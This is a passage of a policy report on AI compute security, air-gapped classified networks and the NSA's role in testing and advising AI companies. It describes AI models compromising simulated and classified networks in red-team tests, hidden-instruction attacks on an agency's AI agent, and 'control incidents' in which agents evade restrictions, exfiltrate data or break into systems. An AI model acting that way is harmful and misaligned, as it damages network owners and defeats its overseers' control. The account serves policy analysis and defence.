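Start-ups alone therefore asked for about 17 months of the whole machine. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the time available to them. By comparison, the entire open access call for scientists came to about two months. London Economics observed that demand was beginning to "appear constrained by system capacity", particularly because of the allocations through Sovereign AI.

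Officials' main answer is to build more capacity. A second consultancy, Technopolis, forecasts that British demand for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, a roughly thirtyfold increase that would outpace even a twentyfold expansion of AIRR. The forecast deserves caution, because its starting figure implies that about four million high-end chips work all year for British users. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of demand. This cannot be a share of those GPU hours, because Isambard-AI supplies well under 1 per cent of them. The estimate probably comes from a survey that, as Technopolis acknowledges, was likely to over-represent users of national facilities.

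Until the new machines arrive, officials have to choose who gets time on AIRR. DSIT's principles for AIRR include "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", which means that anyone may apply, but officials will not spread the time thinly. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists two simpler routes that smaller groups can still use, Gateway and Rapid Access. Sovereign AI is also paying companies to find ways to get more work out of AIRR's existing chips.

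Wide access creates a security problem that money cannot easily solve. AIRR is valuable because a chemist in Leeds or a five-person company in Belfast can use it, but each new project adds more people with accounts on the same computers. Isambard-AI's operators have to assume that a few of those accounts will be compromised. If they vetted every user as the Defense Department vets its contractors, foreign doctoral students and small companies would be the first to drop out.

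British officials concentrate their checks on the users whose work matters most. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI gives AIRR time to "a small number of strategically significant AI companies", which must pass due diligence. Its priorities include systems with both civilian and military uses. Applicants to the open access call answer questions on "trusted research and innovation", the government's phrase for guarding research against hostile states, but reviewers do not score the answers. Due diligence on a start-up shows whether the company is trustworthy, but it does not protect the company's model weights from other users of the machine that stores them.

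Los Alamos dealt with a similar conflict by buying separate supercomputers for weapons research and open science. Britain could give AISI and the most sensitive start-ups a smaller, separate machine with fewer users and no direct internet connection. This would be less flexible, because scientists could not use that machine's idle hours and AISI could not borrow thousands of extra chips for a week. For now the government has chosen shared machines. DSIT promised AISI computing "embedded within trusted environments" but did not publish how those environments would separate AISI's work from other users'.

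## What tests and intrusions show about isolated networks

British officials have not published how they separate AISI's work from that of other users, and governments disclose even less about their classified networks. Outsiders therefore have to judge separation by its known failures and the few tests whose results become public. This evidence overrepresents failures, because an agency that stops an attack on a secret network has little reason to announce it. It also covers very different targets, and a break-in at a company's personnel system is weak evidence about the security of a network with no outside connection.

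### Two worms that crossed on memory sticks

In 2008, someone plugged an infected memory stick into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm on it, later known as agent.btz, spread through the networks of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, and reached both classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, disclosed the episode two years later in *Foreign Affairs* and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The Pentagon took more than a year to clean its computers and banned memory sticks for part of that time.

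Controls on removable media failed. Staff used the same memory sticks on both sides of the gap, and the worm copied itself onto each one. The lack of an internet connection still helped, because the worm could not contact its operators from a classified machine. Any secrets it gathered could leave only if somebody later carried a stick back to a connected computer. Lynn described the worm as poised to deliver military plans to an adversary, but did not claim that it had delivered any.

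Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, was built for sabotage. It reached the isolated computers at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. The security company Symantec traced its spread to five organisations in Iran, and Kaspersky, another security company, later identified them as firms that mostly worked on industrial equipment. The attackers therefore seem to have relied on suppliers with a legitimate reason to bring files into the plant. Controls on removable media failed again at Natanz, and the plant's trust in its contractors left it exposed.

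Stuxnet's developers could not control it once it was inside, so they had to write its instructions in advance. They did not need it to send anything back, which makes sabotage across an air gap easier than theft. The difference is especially large for AI models. A worm that depended on staff carrying 64-gigabyte sticks would need at least 32 outward trips to remove the two-terabyte weights file from the earlier example. An attacker who wanted analysts to use a tampered model would need one inward trip, provided that the file passed the checks on arrival.

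### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden already had access to the NSA's isolated network, so its isolation did not protect the documents he took. In 2013, he was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he had worked as a systems administrator. He copied a large number of Top Secret documents, took them out of the building and gave them to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee later put the number he removed at about 1.5 million, which his supporters dispute. The NSA did not adequately limit what an administrator could read and copy, and its monitoring failed to catch his unusual downloads.

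Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. Starting in 2022, he shared secrets about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with a group on Discord, a chat service. At first he typed them out, and later he posted photographs of printed pages. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

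Teixeira had a valid Top Secret clearance, and the system let him read files about Ukraine even though his job gave him no need to know what they contained. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work and that some of them had failed to report it properly.

Printing or photographing pages is a practical way to steal documents but not frontier model weights. At 3,000 characters a page, a two-terabyte model would fill more than 600 million pages. An administrator could still copy the weights to a portable drive, as Snowden did with documents. The size of the file helps defenders only if they monitor large copies and somebody looks at the alerts.

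### Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks.

Warner spoke at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, not an intelligence hearing. The official page for *AI and the American Dream* (2026) describes an open session on innovation and affordability, with witnesses from an industry association and three research institutes. No witness could speak for the NSA, and Warner could hardly have discussed classified details in public. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that he raised the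 test to argue for compulsory evaluation of frontier models before release.

An unnamed American official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which KIRO 7 carried under the title *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

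Finding an unlocked window is different from climbing through it, and only Warner's version has the model inside. The accounts may be compatible if Mythos found flaws in the first hours and the testers confirmed later that it could use some of them. Warner may also have compressed what he heard, or the official may have played it down. The NSA tests models for several purposes, and the public has almost none of the details needed to interpret this exercise:

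- how many systems the testers included, and how Rudd or Warner counted "almost all";
- what access and information Mythos had at the start;
- whether defenders were watching and could respond;
- how much human specialists helped.

If a system has no outside connection, a model on Anthropic's servers cannot attack it. The testers must have brought Mythos inside, connected it specially, or given it copies of the software to examine. According to The Next Web, the test was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation probes its own defences, and nobody claimed that an outsider had broken in. Even if Warner's account is accurate, the test measured what could happen after an intruder had crossed the air gap.

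Some specialists thought the reaction excessive. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from a company that advises security managers, says that AI speeds up the search for bugs in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. Its experts recommend stronger internal barriers, isolation and detection while organisations plan longer-term upgrades, advice that is sensible whichever version of the story is true.

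More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also wrote to the government that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter asked the government to lift a directive against foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's newest models. Many of the signatories use AI models in their own security work, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their argument is little reassurance to the owners of classified networks, because if other models can do the same work, restricting Mythos will not keep the ability away from hostile states.

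Warner's statement is good reason to suspect that classified systems contain many flaws, but it is not evidence that Mythos, or anyone using it, can get into them from outside.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test that targeted Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate areas for ordinary office work, network management and research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

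Earlier simulations of this kind contained a planted weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that Zero Energy had none. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no account on the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research area without human help.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
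|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Less than eight months later, two models had beaten a network designed to resist them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

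The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could get from the same models.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what the models did.
- A setup error let the models reach protected inner services without first breaking into the outer machines.
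- A Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards.

The absence of defenders probably matters most. A good security team has a fair chance of noticing a 15-hour intrusion, but less chance of noticing a five-hour one at night. The setup error is another limitation, because it removed some of the separation the designers wanted to test. On the other hand, AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

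The models in the Zero Energy test began with the network connection that an air gap is meant to prevent, so the test does not measure how well an air gap works. AISI describes its simulations in general as starting "at the point of initial network access". The models did not have to get past a data diode or a cross-domain solution, or persuade somebody to carry in a disk.

An isolated network would also have cut the attacker off from the AI model. In its median run, GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A worm behind an air gap could not consult a model on outside servers. Its makers would have to write the whole attack in advance, as Stuxnet's did, or include a model that could run on the victim's machines. Open-weight models make the second option conceivable. AISI found in 2025 that they were 6 to 10 months behind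 frontier models in its cyber tests. It later measured a narrower gap, but warned that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly.

A classified network built for AI work has a particular weakness because it already contains a capable model and the chips to run it. An attacker who smuggled in a document with hidden instructions might turn the agency's AI agent against the network. There is no publicly known case of this on a classified network. The risk depends heavily on what the agency lets its agents do. An attacker could do far less with an assistant that can only search documents than with one that can write and run programs.

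The result is relevant to security inside a classified network. AISI cautions that a network wholly on a company's own premises is unusual today because most organisations rely on outside cloud services, but classified networks normally do without them. Unlike Zero Energy, real classified networks also have old equipment and thousands of users, which generally make an intruder's work easier, but they should have people watching them. An agency that relies on its air gap and neglects its internal defences would be vulnerable if a worm or a bribed employee got an attack inside.

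### The CIA's open-source system and Anthropic's offices

In 2026, hackers breached a connected intelligence system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used for open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public and commercial information. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) confirmed the breach on 24 November and quoted a source as saying that no other systems were at risk at that point. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems.

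Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) reports similar statements from officials at both agencies. These accounts agree, but all came from the government's side within a day of the news, before any full public investigation. According to the Associated Press's *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026), it was unclear who was responsible and what information they had obtained.

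If the officials are right, the hackers reached only the unclassified side. Separation is meant to produce that result, but it is also possible that the hackers never tried to reach the classified side. The breach may still matter, because a log of analysts' searches can be sensitive even when the material they search is public. Officials have not disclosed whether the hackers saw such a log. An agency cannot avoid this exposure by isolating everything, because a tool for studying new public information has to receive it from outside.

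The intrusion at Anthropic was less serious. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, disclosed it themselves, saying that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

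Cathedral attacked an ordinary office network through a supplier, so the attack is no evidence about Claude's security on a classified network. It is also only weak evidence that Anthropic's weights are safe, because Cathedral wanted to demonstrate a problem and publicise it, whereas a spy would have quietly continued. Salary records and internal messages could help a spy find out who administers the systems that hold the weights, and which of those people might be short of money.

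### Updates, suppliers and staff

An air gap removes live control from outside and a fast route for stolen data, both of which most intruders rely on. Attackers must instead use whatever still has to enter or leave the network, mainly data, software updates, suppliers' products and people.

NSA Net, the NSA's classified internal network, suffered intermittent outages from 17 November 2026, and the agency closed its headquarters to most staff that evening. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A source told Matishak that classified national security work continued unimpeded. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network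 appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

According to Clayton, this was a maintenance problem and not an attack, but it shows that the NSA's secret network uses some of the same software as the public internet, so it has some of the same flaws and needs many of the same repairs. Isolation gives the agency time to test a repair, since an attacker cannot reach the flaw directly from outside. That time is less useful if somebody already inside has a model that finds flaws in hours. Hurrying is also risky, because a rushed update can stop people working and every update brings in another file from outside.

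A file brought onto an isolated network may itself contain the attack. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates. SolarWinds had digitally signed them, so checking the signature would not have revealed the tampering. The updates could have carried the code onto an isolated network too, but there it could not have received commands or sent files out. The attackers would have had to build any damage into the update in advance, because they would have lacked the live control that let them choose victims and explore their networks. The Energy Department, one of the victims, said that the malware had reached only its business networks and had not affected the national security functions of its nuclear weapons agency.

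Staff are the hardest part of the problem, because even a perfectly isolated machine needs an administrator. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director announced that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 per cent, mostly by automating their work. The Defense Department's inspector general completed a report on the agency's defences against insiders in 2016. The security writer Schneier relates in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* that the inspector found the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number who could download and transfer Top Secret data. It had not fully installed software to monitor privileged users, and it did not always lock its server racks.

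## How the NSA advises AI companies and tests their models

The NSA now advises American AI companies on protecting their model weights, although it did not always lock its own server racks. Its director also decides which of the companies' models can hack well enough to need special scrutiny. The NSA has no general power to give these companies orders, and its role in private AI development began as advice. By December 2026, press reports described something closer to regulation.

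### From orders to advice

The NSA's authority is strongest over national security systems. A 1990 presidential directive made the agency's director the "national manager" for their security, and the White House memorandum that rescinded it in June 2026 kept the title. The director oversees these systems' cryptography and runs a technical centre that certifies their security and tests cross-domain solutions for a list of approved products. But the director must inform an agency's chief information officer before examining that agency's systems. The director "may partner and collaborate" with private companies.

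In September 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced an AI Security Center to bring together the agency's scattered work on AI security. An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. The centre would develop best practices, testing methods and risk frameworks, mainly to help national security agencies and defence contractors adopt AI safely, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. A year later, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, put more emphasis on the companies' interests. He said the centre could be valuable in protecting intellectual property and defending models against misuse, the U.S. Air Force reported.

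The centre first wrote guidance for organisations that use AI models. In April 2024 it issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the FBI, allied agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American civilian networks. The paper recommends isolating stored weights, for example in a separate restricted zone or in tamper-resistant hardware. This would make the weights harder to steal from an organisation's own site, but keeping out a capable state would require much stronger security.

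Guidance on AI data followed in May 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* summarises the risks it covers. Attackers can tamper with material before anyone collects it, for instance by buying an expired web address that a training set still points to and putting false content there. They can also insert false records into the training data itself. Even without tampering, a model trained on last year's network traffic may miss this year's intrusions. The guidance makes ten recommendations, including digitally signing datasets, encrypting data even during processing, and giving a system's outputs the same classification as its inputs. The firm notes that these practices are not specific to AI.

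President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, added model testing to the NSA's role. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for voluntary tests, and directed the agency's centre to develop the ability to run fast, classified tests of how much a model could help hackers. An accompanying framework barred some uses of AI, such as removing human control from decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. Classified testing remained policy because he had included it in an executive order three days earlier.

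### The playbook that Congress shortened

In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood proposed a bill that would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft by foreign states and other well-resourced attackers (congress.wiki, 2025). The agency would have had to map the weak points of advanced data centres and leading developers, identify what would do most harm if stolen, such as model weights and core technical insights, and plan how to detect and stop intrusions. The bill also called for a scenario in which the government built highly secure AI systems itself.

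Congress enacted a narrower duty that December. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the NSA's director to develop guidance "to defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the development process and supply chain that would help an adversary catch up, and strategies for protection and recovery. Weights clearly fit this description, but the section does not name them. It also omits the playbook's references to data centres and its scenario of government-built AI.

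The duty binds only the NSA, and companies may ignore the guidance. The section sets no deadline and lets the director publish at a classified level, so the agency could comply by issuing a document that most AI engineers are not allowed to read. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes another section of the same law that could affect companies more. The Defense Department must write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts, and these will become requirements in the relevant contracts.

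### Voluntary tests under a presidential order

The NSA's testing role comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order sets out a process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure how well a model can attack computer systems.
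2. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The idea is that companies running critical infrastructure, such as power or banking, can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses early.

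An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before they go on sale. The final order states that its testing provisions do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

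Companies could already have their models tested by a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the AI Safety Institute under Trump. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the Commerce Department. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Under the order, the Commerce Department is consulted, but the NSA makes the decision on hacking ability.

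In August, the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke the same day about making American open models the world's preferred choice. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, a company can restrict a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Officials might reply that open models lag behind the most advanced closed ones, so the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities some months earlier.

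### Help for "willing" companies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25, directs national security agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and to help protect the companies that make it. It gave the NSA, the intelligence director and the defence and energy secretaries 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff, supporting research that companies could not do alone and improving the security of data centres.

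The memorandum lists "malicious distillation attacks" as one of the threats. In a distillation attack, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival doesn't need access to the weights, so even perfect security around them would not prevent this kind of copying.

Officials also had to draw up a roadmap for government computing. It should include AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

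The memorandum is stricter with companies that sell to the government. Agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing AI systems the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The Pentagon had expressed the same fear of interference in its dispute with Anthropic.

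| Text | Force | Model weights | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment guidance, April 2024 | Advice | Isolate stored weights | Secure the systems that run the model |
| Playbook bill, June 2025 | Proposal | Identify the harm from their theft | Map their vulnerabilities |
| Section 6601, December 2025 | Binds the NSA | Not named, but covers "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries" | Not named |
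| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Not named, but protects "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries" | Not named |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Binds agencies; partnerships are voluntary | Not named, but offers to "help secure America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" | "enhancing the physical and cyber security of our Nation's data centers" |

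Of these texts, only the 2024 guidance gives practical instructions for protecting model weights, and no private company has to follow it. NIST has a separate draft on AI data centres.

### What the agency knows that a company does not

Because the NSA can sometimes monitor attackers, it can warn a company of an attack before any sign of it appears on the company's own network. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign intelligence service has bought details of an unknown flaw in the program that a developer's engineers use to log in from home. The developer would have no reason to suspect that program until the attack began, but with a warning it could switch the program off the same day.

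If the developer reacts to such a warning, the foreign service may realise that someone has read its messages. The NSA can give the details to employees with clearances, but they may be unable to explain to their colleagues why they must stop using a popular tool. It can instead remove the sensitive details, but busy engineers may ignore the vaguer warning.

The NSA also designs codes to protect government secrets and employs people who break into foreign networks, experience that prepares them well to test defences. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. CAISI's record of evaluations makes the claim about testing doubtful, but the claim about encryption is more convincing because no civilian agency has a comparable group of codebreakers.

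Help with vetting staff could matter as much as technical advice, because a company that recruits worldwide cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign spy agency. But Edward Snowden passed the government's checks before he leaked NSA documents, so relying too heavily on vetting would be risky.

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already provides free security services to defence contractors, and the White House memorandum proposes similar technical support for AI companies. Outsiders have little basis for judging how useful such help is. No NSA warning is publicly known to have stopped a theft of model weights, though the agency would probably keep such a success secret.

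### Access to "all the models"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference near Washington on 27 August 2026 that "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not say which companies were involved or whether any had provided an unreleased model. His remarks left it unclear whether the voluntary testing programme was fully working.

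Defense One points out that "access" can mean several things. If NSA staff use a model through the company's own service, the weights stay where they are, but the company may be able to see sensitive questions. If the agency runs the model on its own machines, the questions stay private, but foreign spies have another place to steal the weights from. An agency that held copies of all the leading American models would be a very attractive target. The executive order requires suitable protection against hackers and insiders for models that developers share, but leaves the details to the framework that officials design.

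Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was already using Mythos, one of the most sensitive models, although the Pentagon, of which the agency is part, had excluded Anthropic. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that by August the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Senator Warner's disputed claim about Mythos concerned a test of American systems.

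Parts of the agency lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration, which has since lifted the restrictions. The episode gives the NSA the same reason as the Pentagon to want more than one supplier.

### A new name and a new kind of incident

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The NSA's centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AI researchers generally reserve the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among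 federal agencies* that some agencies still use "AI".

The NSA centre's official purpose is still to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines its subject as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model can learn the wrong thing from poisoned training data, do the wrong thing when a document it reads contains hidden instructions, and reveal secrets in its answers.

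On 20 October the NSA (2026) joined CISA, NIST's centre and other bodies in publishing guidance on incidents during training and testing. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. The agent might get round restrictions to reach an unauthorised network, move sensitive data out, or find a flaw and use it to break into another system. Most of the NSA's earlier advice dealt with people who attack AI systems.

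The guidance sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from such incidents. To a network defender, an agent that copies files to an outside server looks much like a human intruder, so the NSA's experience is relevant. Isolation also limits what an unreleased model can reach if it behaves unexpectedly. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, so AI companies can refuse.

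### The pause in encryption research

The disagreement over whether the NSA only advises AI companies became public in December 2026. It began with the mathematics of encryption. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages relies on problems that would take an ordinary computer too long to solve in practice. Anyone who found a fast enough method could read the messages.

VandeHei reported on 6 December that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied.

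The day before his article appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer quantum-resistant standards. The NSA had already warned organisations to move to those standards and published instructions for doing so.

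VandeHei also made a more serious claim, that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, in a way that resembles "a secret regulatory regime". He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not identify the models, the officials or the legal basis. He praised the cooperation on encryption as "smart, proactive thinking".

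The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It was helping companies resist foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Reuters, which supplied the story, noted that it too had reported a pause by the AI companies under NSA pressure, and that the NSA was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research. DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

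The statement and the reports can both be accurate, because an official could ask three companies to stop one line of mathematical research and still believe that the government was not slowing AI in general. Two news organisations reported a pause and the NSA did not specifically deny asking for one, so the request probably happened. The evidence that officials held back whole models is much weaker, because it comes from one article's unattributed account.

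Supporters of a pause can argue that it would give banks, hospitals and government agencies time to replace their encryption, which takes years. Until they do, a hostile state that stole a method of breaking it could read their messages. The argument is stronger if the AI companies' own security is weak, because the Chinese government might then soon obtain a discovery made in San Francisco.

A pause at three American companies would not, however, stop mathematicians elsewhere, including those working for the Chinese government. It might also deprive defenders of the knowledge they need to decide which systems to replace first. The case for a pause depends on how far ahead the American companies are. A pause could protect a great deal of traffic if they lead by two years, but with a lead of two months it would mostly delay the people trying to measure the danger.

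The NSA has sought this kind of restraint before. After clashes between the agency and university cryptographers in the late 1970s, a study group of the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication. Some did so for a time, but the agency could not compel most of them, and its influence faded as research spread to more universities and companies.

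### Secret tests and missing rules

Critics had objected to the NSA's role in testing well before December. In June, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, pointed out that a developer can decline to join the programme but cannot stop its model from being labelled "covered". "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," he wrote, in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a customer, insurer or export official might still treat a covered model differently, and the developer would struggle to challenge a test whose contents it did not know.

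The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. A company that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed test of hacking ability would be useful to hackers. But the government could publish how many models it has tested, how long the tests took and how often it asked for changes without revealing any questions.

The civilian testers have also been releasing less information. In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd cited reports that the government had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In August, Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) that many details of the new process remained confidential.

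The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check secret work without making it public. Its main criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that government-funded non-profit research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage.

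The centres would be independent of the AI companies, but they depend on contracts from the Defense Department and other government agencies. They would therefore be better placed to find technical errors than to resist a politically convenient decision. An inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the results could provide a stronger check on such decisions.

The lack of legal limits is a more basic problem than secrecy. The executive order and the White House memorandum both state that they create no rights enforceable against the government. That is normal for presidential documents, but most of this programme is based on these two, and a later president could quickly withdraw them. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional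 rights. Kosiba answers that people at the NSA will always check that its use of AI complies with surveillance law. His assurance covers only the agency's own conduct and does not protect a developer that objects to a request.

A voluntary programme can also pressure a company that depends on the government for other things. The administration buys AI services, controls exports and decides who gets classified work. It had already tried to exclude Anthropic from all military business over a contract dispute. If an official asks a developer to hold back a model, the developer may agree without being ordered to, which leaves no decision for a court to review. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore describes the testing order as "voluntary in form".

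Congress could turn these practices into law, with conditions and a right of appeal. In July Warner proposed a bill with a section on testing frontier models before public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill also lists model theft among the attacks of concern. A law could make testing more coercive than it is now, but companies would know what the government may demand and could challenge anything beyond that.

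### Defending systems and breaking into them

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and both often run the same software. When the agency finds a flaw in that software, it can tell the manufacturer, which protects Americans, or keep the flaw secret and use it against an adversary. The agency will have to make this choice more often if it has an AI model that finds flaws quickly.

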